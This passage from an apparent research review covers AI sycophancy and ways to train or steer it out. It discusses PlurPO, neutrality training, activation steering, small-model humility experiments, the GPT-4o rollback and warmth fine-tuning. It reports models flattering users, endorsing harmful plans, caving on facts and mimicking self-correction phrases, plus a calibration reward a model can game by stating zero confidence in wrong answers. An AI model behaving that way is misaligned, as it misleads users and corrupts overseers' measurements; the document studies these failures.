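GPT-5 mini sorted each reply into one of four groups: openly endorsing the user's action, openly challenging it, implicitly endorsing it (for example, by building advice on it), or neutral. The endorsement rate is the number of open endorsements divided by the total number of open endorsements and open challenges. It excludes neutral replies and implicit endorsements, although implicit endorsements are by far the largest group in general advice. The table gives shares of all replies, with the implicit share calculated as the remainder.

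| Prompts and source of the reply | Open stance | Implicit endorsement | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| General advice: people | 38.3% | 52.2% | 9.5% |
| General advice: Qwen3-8B | 11.5% | 84.6% | 3.9% |
| General advice: PlurPO | 28.2% | 66.2% | 5.6% |
| General advice: DPO-Neutral | 7.8% | 46.8% | 45.4% |
| Harmful plans: Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 51.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmful plans: PlurPO | 85.5% | 4.5% | 10.0% |
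| Harmful plans: DPO-Neutral | 0.6% | 3.3% | 96.1% |

On general advice, the fall from 82.6% to 48.6% came from a rise in open challenges, from about 20 to 145 per 1,000 replies. Open endorsements also rose, from about 95 to 137, so PlurPO mainly taught the model to disagree. This is an improvement if people are the standard, since they openly challenged the user in about 190 of every 1,000 replies. Implicit endorsement also fell, but nearly two thirds of the trained model's replies still accepted the user's action without comment.

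The result on harmful plans is much stronger. Open endorsements fell from about 80 to 24 per 1,000, and implicit endorsements fell from about half of replies to less than a twentieth.

### Costs and limits

PlurPO training, like the "direct advice" prompt, made the model blame more users whom the forum had cleared. Unlike the prompt, it improved the overall score, which gives equal weight to posters who were in the wrong and those who were not. When each side told its own version of a conflict, the trained model excused both narrators about as often as it blamed both, so its errors there did not lean towards criticism. Its verdicts were not very stable, though, as two replies to the same forum post agreed 76% of the time, compared with 55% for coin flips on the same measure.

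How closely the model matches people on general advice depends on tuning. In preliminary tests, where the human endorsement rate was 52.7%, the model's rate was 80.2% with $\alpha$ at 0, 57.3% at 0.5 and 33.2% at 0.8. The rate also fell with every round of training, from 83.4% to 70.1% to 45.0%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the settings using separate questions of the same kind, which is fair, but more training would have pushed the rate too low. A developer with no human replies for comparison would have trouble knowing when to stop.

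Training on simulated people also had the side effect of sometimes making the model speak as someone in the user's story and describe that person's hurt feelings. It did this in 26.7% of replies after the main training on harmful plans. One more round of preference training against this reduced the rate to 4.9%.

PlurPO mostly preserved instruction following. On IFEval, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 4.1 8B showed no significant loss, while Phi-4 lost four or five points after training on general advice or harmful plans. IFEval was the only capability benchmark, so PlurPO's effect on knowledge and mathematics is unknown.

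A larger gap in the evidence is that the team trained a separate model for each dataset and tested it only on prompts of the same kind. A model that has learned to condemn harmful plans might also scold people who ask ordinary questions, and the published tests would not reveal it. The method also needed adjusting for other model families. With the original settings, Llama's simulated people vetoed every reply, which left no pairs to train on. But the pairs from Qwen3-8B also worked for training Qwen3-32B, so a developer need not repeat the simulation for a larger model in the same family.

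Current frontier models may have less of this problem to remove, since Isley and colleagues found almost no deference in three of them.

### Training a model to be neutral

A simpler idea is to train the model to take no side. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained DPO-Neutral to do this, starting from the same Qwen3-8B. They sampled ten replies to each question, half with an instruction to neither endorse nor critique, and used DPO to favour any reply that GPT-5 mini labelled neutral.

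The training made replies neutral, as intended. Of DPO-Neutral's replies to harmful plans, 96.1% were neutral and only 0.6% took an open stance. But the original model had openly challenged about 73 of every 1,000 such plans, and the training removed almost all of those challenges along with the endorsements. The endorsement rate is also nearly meaningless now, because with only about six open stances in 1,000 replies, one more or one fewer would change it by many points.

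The neutral replies still supported the user in other ways. On ELEPHANT's measures, DPO-Neutral comforted users and accepted their framing significantly more often than PlurPO did. In one prompt, a user says that they don't really love their girlfriend and cheated on her last weekend. DPO-Neutral replies that the user's feelings are valid and that the episode does not define their worth, but it offers no view on the cheating. The PlurPO model calls the cheating a betrayal of trust and tells the user to be honest with her.

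The wording of the label probably explains much of this. GPT-5 mini was instructed to count a reply as neutral if it addressed only the user's feelings or character, so a purely comforting reply fully met the training target. A label that required the model to weigh both people's interests might have produced quite different replies. The experiment is therefore better evidence about carelessly defined training targets than about neutrality.

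It is still a useful warning, because a developer could easily make the same mistake. Someone who tracked only open endorsement would conclude that the problem was gone, when hedging and comfort had replaced it. Pandey and colleagues reported a similar drift towards hedged agreement under steering, but in only a handful of cases. This shift matters to users too, because earlier research that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite found that people tend to read a neutral reply as approval.

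Neutrality looks less bad on general advice. DPO-Neutral implicitly endorsed the user in 46.8% of replies, less often than PlurPO and slightly less often than people. But it stayed neutral nearly five times as often as people did, which is a failing when the user has asked for advice.

### Steering on assumptions about the user

Comforting replies might also come from mistaken assumptions about what users want. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to describe the person behind each message. On personal questions, the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation". Having a model score its assumptions before replying could make the reply more sycophantic, so prompting for them is not a remedy.

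The team instead used activation steering on nine assumptions about the user, such as whether the user wants emotional support, wants information or is in the right. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B scored thousands of messages from 0 to 1 on each assumption. The team then trained probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models, averaged over the whole message. They used each probe's weights as a steering vector, which they added or subtracted at several strengths.

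Steering against the assumptions that users are right or want support or validation generally made replies less validating and less vague. Steering towards the assumption that users want information or practical help also reduced validation, but had no significant effect on vagueness and only a small one on framing. For most probes, the rank correlation between steering strength and validation was above 0.89, which shows a steady trend but doesn't measure its size.

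Steering towards the assumption that "the user wants objectivity" made replies more indirect, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a less objective model is more opinionated, and therefore more direct. A developer who steers a model towards objectivity to get franker advice may get more hedging instead.

Steering with assumption vectors seemed to reduce reply quality less than steering with vectors from probes trained on sycophancy itself. The team measured quality with ArmoRM, a model that predicts how highly people would rate a reply. Assumption steering lowered the ArmoRM score by at most about 10% at the strengths they recommend, while direct steering lowered it by more than 50% in the worst case for a similar reduction in sycophancy. However, people often like comforting replies, so a model of their ratings may give lower scores to frank replies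 as well as to damaged ones. The direct vectors were also probe weights, which Sadeghi and Becker found can steer much less effectively than a difference of means. A difference-of-means sycophancy vector would have been a stronger baseline, and tests of knowledge and mathematics would have measured damage better.

The effects on factual sycophancy were weak and inconsistent. This fits the evidence that agreement on facts and flattery in advice depend on partly different directions. However, the team scored factual answers using crude text matching.

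A survey suggests one reason models might misread users. For questions that hinted at a wish for reassurance, 94% of participants thought that someone asking another person wanted reassurance or comfort, but only 58% would expect it from an AI. For posts from the Reddit forum, the figures were 68% and 54%. The wording may explain some of the gap, because one group judged what the asker wanted and the other imagined asking the question themselves. More than half still expected support from the AI, so steering every conversation away from comfort would disappoint many users.

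### The training stage at which sycophancy appears

A common explanation for sycophancy is that preference training rewards agreeable replies, which people tend to prefer. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this in *ELEPHANT*. In preference data on personal advice, preferred replies were more often validating than rejected ones (38% versus 33%) and more often indirect (58% versus 54%). The two groups did not differ reliably in how often they accepted the user's framing.

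*Don't Blame The Preferences* tests the explanation directly, using three model families whose developers published a copy from each stage of training: pre-training on general text, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Two of the families also went through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies after each stage.

| Test and model | Pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
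|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice: SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Personal advice: OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Personal advice: Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| Stated opinions: SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Stated opinions: OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Stated opinions: Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Caving on facts: SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
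| Caving on facts: OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Caving on facts: Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

On personal advice, the scores rose by 27 to 35 points during supervised fine-tuning and by at most 4 during preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. Caving, by contrast, was highest before any fine-tuning. The largest late increase, nearly 12 points for OLMo 3 on stated opinions, came during the final reinforcement learning.

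The increase during supervised fine-tuning is less certain than it looks. A pre-trained model does not yet answer as an assistant, so the researchers gave it a different prompt format and scored only its coherent replies on the advice test. Some of the increase may reflect the model learning to address a user. The comparison between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which is the one that counts against the usual explanation, doesn't have this problem.

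The team also searched the training data for the source of the behaviour. They built a sycophancy vector for each model with contrastive activation addition and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. In two of the three families, preference data activated the vector about as strongly on average, but there was far less of it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from these scores which data caused the behaviour. Because the vector came from two-option questions about opinions, it may miss much of the comforting language in personal advice.

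They conclude that developers should start earlier, by choosing and rewriting the data for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, because work on preferences alone may not be enough. Cleaner data would leave less to remove, but developers don't have to remove a habit at the stage where it appears. PlurPO and the DPO models in *ELEPHANT* all started from finished chat models, and preference training changed most of the targeted behaviours substantially.

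The difference probably comes from the preference pairs. In ordinary preference data, the preferred reply is only slightly more likely than the rejected one to comfort the user, so DPO mostly trains the model on other qualities. When a developer builds pairs that differ in the unwanted behaviour, every pair carries information about it. However, DPO failed on framing even with purpose-built pairs. If supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can create the habit, another round after the repair could bring it back, so the developer should test the final model again.

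## Training humility and self-checking into small models

Most of the preference training that worked on personal advice used models with about 8 billion parameters. Sadasivan tried to give much smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.3 billion parameters, the disposition to admit uncertainty, check their own work and respond to correction. Models this small can run on devices like phones.

His study is about installing dispositions, but it also bears on removing them, because each of these habits has an opposite that developers want to get rid of. A model that admits doubt when, and only when, it is likely to be wrong is no longer overconfident. Hedging on every answer would replace overconfidence with a different fault.

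Sadasivan tried fine-tuning, then damping selected attention heads, then using a probe to decide when the model should hedge, but none of these worked. He tested each method on only two or three of his five models, and only Google's Gemma 4 E2B was tested with all three.

### A gain that came from cutting answers short

Larger open-weight models produced the 1,085 training examples in four stages. The first stage supplied warmth, the second rigour and the third criticism, and the last put the reply into a standard format with honest statements of uncertainty. Sadasivan trained Qwen3-0.6B on the results with LoRA and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The model's score appeared to double, from 14.6% to 29.9%. A judge also rated it 33.9 points higher on expressing uncertainty appropriately. He had drafted a paper about these gains before a second check overturned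 both.

The coding gain came from the limit on reply length. A program that stops halfway fails its tests, however good the first half is. These are the scores at the original limit and at twice that length, with the number of problems solved that each percentage implies:

| Reply limit | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 14.6% (24) | 29.9% (49) | +15.3 |
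| 1,024 tokens | 36.0% (59) | 28.0% (46) | −8.0 |

With a higher token limit, the original model solved 35 more problems and the fine-tuned one solved three fewer, so the 512-token limit had mostly lowered the original model's score. Sadasivan's explanation is confusing because he blames the long reasoning that the fine-tuned model wrote before its code, which should have lowered the fine-tuned model's score instead.

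The loss of 8 points, or 13 problems, could also be due to chance. Even 1,024 tokens may have been too few. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) allowed Qwen3 models the recommended 32,768 tokens. Lee's experiments on user pushback had a similar problem because short replies hid most of the self-correction.

The apparent gain in expressing uncertainty came from inconsistent judging. The judge's instructions differed between the two models, and it scored hedging phrases from the training data as good judgment, whether or not the hedging was appropriate. Sadasivan then scored the same 500 cases with identical instructions and settings. The fine-tuned model got 12.07 out of 25 and the original got 12.39, so the training made almost no difference.

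### The phrases without the ability

Sadasivan next gave the 0.6-billion-parameter model scripted conversations in which its first answer was wrong and the user corrected it. The fine-tuned model recovered in 7.5% of them, compared with 10.5% for the original. It had learned to write phrases like "let me reconsider", but not to find a better answer. He calls this "self-correction theater". He doesn't report the number of conversations, so the 3-point drop may be noise, but there was no sign of improvement.

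The same approach damaged Qwen3-1.7B much more. Its score on a different coding test fell from 83.5% to 67.7% when Sadasivan trained only the attention weights, and to 62.8% when he trained the other modules too. Masking the reasoning in the training data lowered it to 51.2%, and adding DPO did not help. He found that 89% of the teachers' replies were essays, and the trained model had begun to answer coding questions with essays about code. These results are weak evidence about whether a small model can learn humility, because training on essays about any subject might have had the same effect.

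Sadasivan therefore moved to French cooking and to Gemma 4 E2B. For each of 100 test questions, another model listed three to five facts that a good answer should contain. Gemma's answers included 45.2% of these facts before training and 37.9% after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. He checked the training replies and found the right facts in them, so bad data does not explain the drop.

For Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma, he reports a large loss of ability after training but gives no scores for humility or self-checking. His conclusion that fine-tuning failed to change these dispositions is therefore based only on the smallest model.

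### Damping selected attention heads

In the second attempt, Sadasivan left the weights unchanged. He chose the attention heads whose activations differed most between right and wrong answers, and multiplied their output by a number below 1 as the model ran.

| Model | Disposition | Change in disposition | Change in content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | Humility | None | 7 points worse |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Self-checking | Wrong direction | None |
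| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Humility | No steady trend | Fell, then recovered |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, repeated | Humility | Wrong direction | Worse |

The third row looked promising at one setting, but a repeat with a new random seed did not confirm it. In a fifth variant, he chose the heads by direction instead of size and found nothing he considered worth damping.

That fifth variant had seemed to start from a strong signal. Sadasivan used Cohen's $d$ to measure how well each head separated right answers from wrong ones. It is the gap between two averages divided by the spread within the groups, essentially the same measure as Braun and colleagues' $d'$. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large, and the best heads exceeded 1.3. Yet the average activations for right and wrong answers pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.96 and 0.998. For example, averages of (10,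 0) and (10, 2) have a similarity of 0.98, but if the second number varies by only 1.5 from one reply to another, $d$ is 2 / 1.5, or about 1.3. Sadasivan concludes that the effect looked large only because he was dividing a tiny difference by an even smaller spread.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a small difference may still be real if it is large compared with the spread around it. A more serious problem is that he found the direction and measured $d$ on the same replies. As Aamir and Bin Adil found with their pilot probe, this can make noise look like a strong signal when there are many dimensions. With 50 right and 50 wrong replies, 128 unrelated numbers in each activation, and random labels, the expected $d$ is about $\sqrt{2 \times 128 / 50}$, or 2.3. Correlations between the numbers in a real activation lower this figure, but picking the best of many heads raises it.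 Measuring $d$ on new replies would have shown whether the signal was real.

The method was also blunt. Heads that differ between right and wrong answers may be involved in knowing the answer rather than in admitting doubt. Damping a head also weakens its whole output, whereas Genadi and colleagues pushed heads in a chosen direction and did reduce caving in a 3-billion-parameter model. Sadasivan did not try the MLPs or the residual stream, so his results don't rule out that some other intervention while the model runs could change these dispositions.

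### Confidence that does not track correctness

Before the third attempt, Sadasivan measured how Gemma 4 E2B normally expresses confidence about cooking. He counted an answer as right if it contained at least half of the required facts, and had another model label each answer's tone.

| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 53 | 5 |
| Wrong answers | 38 | 4 |

Gemma sounded confident in 91.4% of its right answers and 90.5% of its wrong ones, so users could learn almost nothing from its tone about whether an answer was right. But the sample had only 100 answers, so the true gap could be about 10 points in either direction. Many of the answers marked wrong may also have been incomplete rather than false, and a model that leaves out important facts has no particular reason to sound unsure about the ones it includes.

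Other small models have the same fault when they state their confidence as a number. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its trivia answers, although only 57.2% were right. Its stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.74 for the much larger Gemma 3 27B, so the problem may shrink with size.

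Sadasivan hoped that Gemma's activations would show uncertainty that its wording did not. He trained a probe on the last layer's activations at the final token of each reply to predict whether the reply was right. If this worked, a small program could add a hedge whenever the probe predicted a mistake. In five-fold cross-validation, which tests each fifth of the data with a probe trained on the rest, the AUROC was 0.683 on 100 questions. On 193 fresh questions it was 0.516, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

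Cross-validation tests the probe on answers it has not seen, but they come from the same set of questions. A probe can do well by learning which topics in that set Gemma handles badly, which doesn't help if the next set covers other topics. Sadasivan describes the two sets as coming from the same distribution, but this is doubtful because Gemma answered 58% of the first set correctly and 28.5% of the second. The original score also depended on how accuracy was graded. When a judge rated accuracy on a five-point scale instead of checking the list of facts, the AUROC in cross-validation was only 0.533.

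Probes for hedging, self-checking, teaching style and completeness did no better, scoring between 0.44 and 0.52 on the fresh questions. Averaging the last four layers raised the score for correctness to 0.557. Sadasivan repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B and got 0.519, but that model answered only 9 of the 193 fresh questions correctly, so its score could easily be off by 0.2 and provides almost no evidence.

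He concludes that a small model's activations at the final token show that it has finished a long, confident answer, not whether the answer is true. This may hold for that position, but the information is sometimes available elsewhere. In Gemma 3 4B, Cacioli's probe reached 0.837 in a middle layer at the last token of the answer, and 0.805 in the last layer. Those answers were short trivia, and the probe had 2,000 of them to learn from. In programming, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) also predicted whether a model would solve a problem before it had written any tokens, with an AUROC of 0.881 on new tasks, compared with 0.657 from prompt length alone. A better test of the cooking model would read several positions and use far more than 100 answers.

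### Does a uniform style crowd out content?

Sadasivan also suggests an explanation for the damage done by fine-tuning. All the cooking replies opened warmly, used headers and kept the same tone, while the facts changed between replies. Training therefore reinforced the style every time but any particular fact only rarely. He thinks attention shifted towards style until the model could no longer retrieve its knowledge. This could be tested by training one copy of the model on replies in a single style and another on the same facts in many styles. He did not run that test, so the evidence has to come from other work.

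Researchers have known for some time that models pick up style easily. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) describes models that learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but remained weak on facts. This shows only that style is easier to learn than facts, while Sadasivan makes the further claim that learning the style does harm.

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, prove that it can, in a toy classifier. The classifier has to answer yes or no, and has several ways of wording each answer. It gives every wording a score and picks the highest. If $c$ is the evidence for yes, and $s_{\text{yes}}$ and $s_{\text{no}}$ are the bonuses that training has given to the favourite wording of each answer, it says yes when

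$$c + s_{\text{yes}} - s_{\text{no}} > 0$$

Suppose the correct answer is "yes" and $c$ = 1. If the teacher strongly favors one wording of "no" over any wording of "yes", training might produce bonuses of 1.6 for "no" and 0.3 for "yes". The sum is 1 + 0.3 − 1.6 = −0.3, so the classifier outputs "no" even though every training example was correct. Training that rewards any correct wording equally creates no such bonuses and causes no errors in this model.

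The proof fits Sadasivan's case imperfectly because it requires the teacher's preference to be stronger for one answer than for the other. If the preference is equally strong for both, the bonuses cancel, at least early in training. That may be true here, since Sadasivan's replies had much the same style whatever the question. The errors in the toy classifier also disappear if training continues for long enough in small steps.

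Experiments on a real model of similar size are evidence against the idea that a uniform format is enough to cause the damage. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 1.5B to answer short factual questions in a fixed format, then tested it on other facts it had known before this training.

| Training | Accuracy on other known facts |
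|---|---|
| Known facts only | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts | 78.0% |
| Known and new facts, attention weights only | 93.1% |

The new facts did most of the harm, and the format did little by itself. Gemma's cooking lessons probably contained many facts that were new to it, which could also explain its losses. However, Sadasivan trained only Gemma's attention weights, and in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment that restriction largely protected the old facts. The answers in that experiment were also only a few words long, and a uniform style may matter more in a page of prose.

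Another possibility is that the teachers' replies were too unlike anything the small models would have written. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that forgetting depended on how far training moved a model's output from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, and not on the training method. If so, replies in many styles would do as much damage as replies in one, as long as they were equally unlike the model's own. However, *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found the expected relationship on one dataset and often the reverse on another, though with only six training runs for each combination of model and task. Training on familiar text can also make a model worse. Qwen3-4B got worse at coding when Lee and Liang trained it on its own unchecked solutions, but improved by 8.3 points when they trained it on solutions that had passed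 its own repeated checks.

Imitation can also improve a model's accuracy. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, studied six models trained to copy the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Their average accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.0%, and that of the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 69.3% to 77.7%. The students copied the length of the teacher's reasoning but not its disposition to reason for longer when that was useful. The correlation between how long the teacher reasoned about a problem and how long the problem takes people was 0.64. For the students, this correlation fell from 0.53 before training to 0.34 after it.

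This work supports Sadasivan's claim that small models learn the surface features of a habit more readily than the habit itself, but it doesn't establish that the uniform style caused their loss of knowledge. Varying the style is still an easy precaution. In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), it helped Llama 3.2 1B more than varying the topics did, although the task was classifying requests, not writing advice.

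### Training on the model's own mistakes

Sadasivan's training data had a simpler flaw. Larger models wrote the hedges, so a hedge at best marked where the larger model was uncertain. The examples contained no information about where the small model was likely to be wrong, which is what it needed to learn.

Cacioli set the training targets from the student model's own answers. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the more often it was right, the higher the confidence it was trained to state, from 5% for no correct answers to 95% for ten. The planned experiment kept only questions the model usually got right. It failed, with the AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509, because nearly all the examples taught high confidence. An unplanned second run included the questions the model got wrong, and the AUROC rose to 0.774 on new questions. Shuffling the confidence targets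 removed the gain, so it did not come only from learning the answer format.

The result needs to be replicated. The fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on trivia by 7.5 points, and the model almost always stated its confidence as either 5% or 95%. Answers given with 95% confidence were right 77.1% of the time. Still, unlike Sadasivan's, this fine-tuning made a small model's expressions of doubt informative. Gemma 3 4B is nearly twice the size of his largest model, so size may also have helped.

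He names training on checkable outcomes as the most plausible approach left. Because a program either passes its tests or fails them, a developer can reward a model for catching its own bugs instead of for sounding careful. *Project Aletheia* (Dixit, Liang and Telang, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on verified examples of making a mistake, noticing it and going back. The model then did the same on puzzles with strict rules, but only occasionally.

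Rewarding correct answers alone would not produce humility. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that it makes models excessively confident in their wrong answers. The natural remedy is to reward accurate confidence too, but a poorly chosen reward can backfire, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Suppose that a model states confidence $c$ and receives $1 - k(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-kc^2$ for a wrong one, where $k$ sets the weight on confidence. If its chance of being right is $p$ and it honestly states $c = p$, its average reward is

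$$p - kp(1-p)$$

With $k = 3$ and a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns 0.3 − 0.63 = −0.33 on average. The model could instead earn 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which would be perfectly calibrated but useless. With $k = 1$, an honest attempt earns 0.09 on average, so trying is the better choice. Tan and colleagues prove that this holds for every probability $p$ of being right as long as $k$ is at most 1. They also observed models giving up on some questions in this way on ordinary datasets when the reward allowed it. A developer who trains for humility therefore has to track accuracy as well, or the model may learn to give wrong answers with low confidence instead of trying to answer correctly.

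## Large models: the GPT-4o rollback, warmth training and Claude

Sadasivan's small models learned the phrases that go with a good habit but not the habit itself. A large model can also learn a bad habit from training meant to improve it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

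The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published no figures on how much the new prompt helped, and it started the rollback so soon afterwards that nobody can tell whether a prompt alone would have been enough. The rollback also provides little evidence about fine-tuning, because OpenAI returned to an earlier version that flattered less, and lost the update's other changes, rather than training the flattery out of the new model. A developer can roll back a model to remove a behavior only when the behavior is new.

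### How the update passed its tests

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each reply on several reward signals and combines the scores. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

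An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have 10%, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.63. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, and training starts to favour flattery.

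OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that sycophancy on personal advice mostly appeared during supervised fine-tuning. The GPT‑4o episode suggests that a late change to the rewards can make sycophancy much worse, even if it usually starts in supervised fine-tuning.

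OpenAI's pre-launch tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality mostly looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. A small group of users also tried the new model and seemed to like it. Their approval was unlikely to reveal the problem, because people often approve of flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy.

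OpenAI trusted the quantitative results over its testers' judgement, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also planned to reduce sycophancy through both training and system prompts.

### Training models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) deliberately produced a similar failure by fine-tuning five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o) to sound warmer. The study adds a trait, but it is relevant to removing traits because many developers want a friendly model that isn't sycophantic.

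*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a preprint, used training data from ChatGPT conversations that people had donated. The researchers took equal numbers of several kinds of request, including factual, creative and technical ones, for a total of 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply, with instructions to validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and write as if to a trusted friend, while leaving all the facts unchanged. The researchers compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals to check this.

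The researchers used LoRA to train the four open-weight models and OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o. They measured warmth with a score that compares how likely a text is after a phrase such as "My friend said" with how likely it is after one such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after the second pass.

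The test questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. Before the training, error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Afterwards they rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

The researchers also tested each question with an added sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, described a relationship with the model or said how much the answer mattered. In other versions the user suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

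| What the user added | Extra errors (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| The stakes | 7.4 |
| A relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| Admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

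Most of the extra errors after a wrong belief come from a general loss of accuracy, though, rather than from sycophancy. In the same analysis, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 points higher even when the user expressed no belief or emotion. Only the remaining increase of about 4 points comes from a stronger tendency to follow the user.

The abstract gives a larger range, from 10 to 30 points. The averages in the paper run from about 5 to 12, so the top of the abstract's range must describe particular models and conditions. Even the averages are substantial for a change that was supposed to affect only style.

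### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning on any data can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the warm models for general damage. These models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and school mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The training had therefore not caused a general loss of ability in the larger models. A developer who ran only these benchmarks would have missed the problem, much as OpenAI did.

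Shorter answers explained little of the warm models' loss of accuracy. Their answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and longer answers tended to be slightly more accurate. But adjusting for length reduced the main effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The best control was a second training run on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The team did this with Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the original models to 13 points below. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

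The comparison with the cold version makes it hard to blame fine-tuning in general. It doesn't isolate warmth perfectly, because a concise reply differs from a comforting one in more than tone. It is also less exact for GPT-4o, because the researchers had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version to keep training stable, whereas they used identical settings for the open-weight models.

The rewriting instructions asked GPT-4o to validate feelings, and *ELEPHANT* counts validation as a form of social sycophancy. The training may therefore have taught the models to validate people's feelings, and this habit may have spread to people's factual claims. Training for warmth with less validation might reduce accuracy less. The authors suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they did not test this.

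The steering results also link warmth to sycophancy. When Ogasawara and colleagues subtracted a sycophancy vector, the model lost much of its warmth, while warmth training increased sycophancy. These results don't show that the two are inseparable, because neither study used a method designed to change one without the other.

### Warmth from a system prompt

Ibrahim and colleagues also put the warmth instructions into the system prompts of Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o, without any training. Accuracy tended to fall, but by less than after fine-tuning and less consistently across models and tests. When the user stated a wrong belief, performance still fell by up to 14 points in Qwen and 12 in Llama.

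Prompting is therefore a safer way to make these models warmer, but it still has risks. It may be safer partly because it increases warmth less, and only a comparison at equal warmth could rule that out.

Having the model reword a finished reply, as Isley and colleagues did, may be even safer. The warmth study also used rewritten replies that were supposed to keep the content of existing answers, but it trained models on them. A model trained this way has to produce the answer and the warmth together, and nothing in the training makes it work out the answer first. Isley and colleagues studied moral conflicts in newer models, so rewording still needs to be tested on factual questions.

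### Teaching Claude with advice instead of examples

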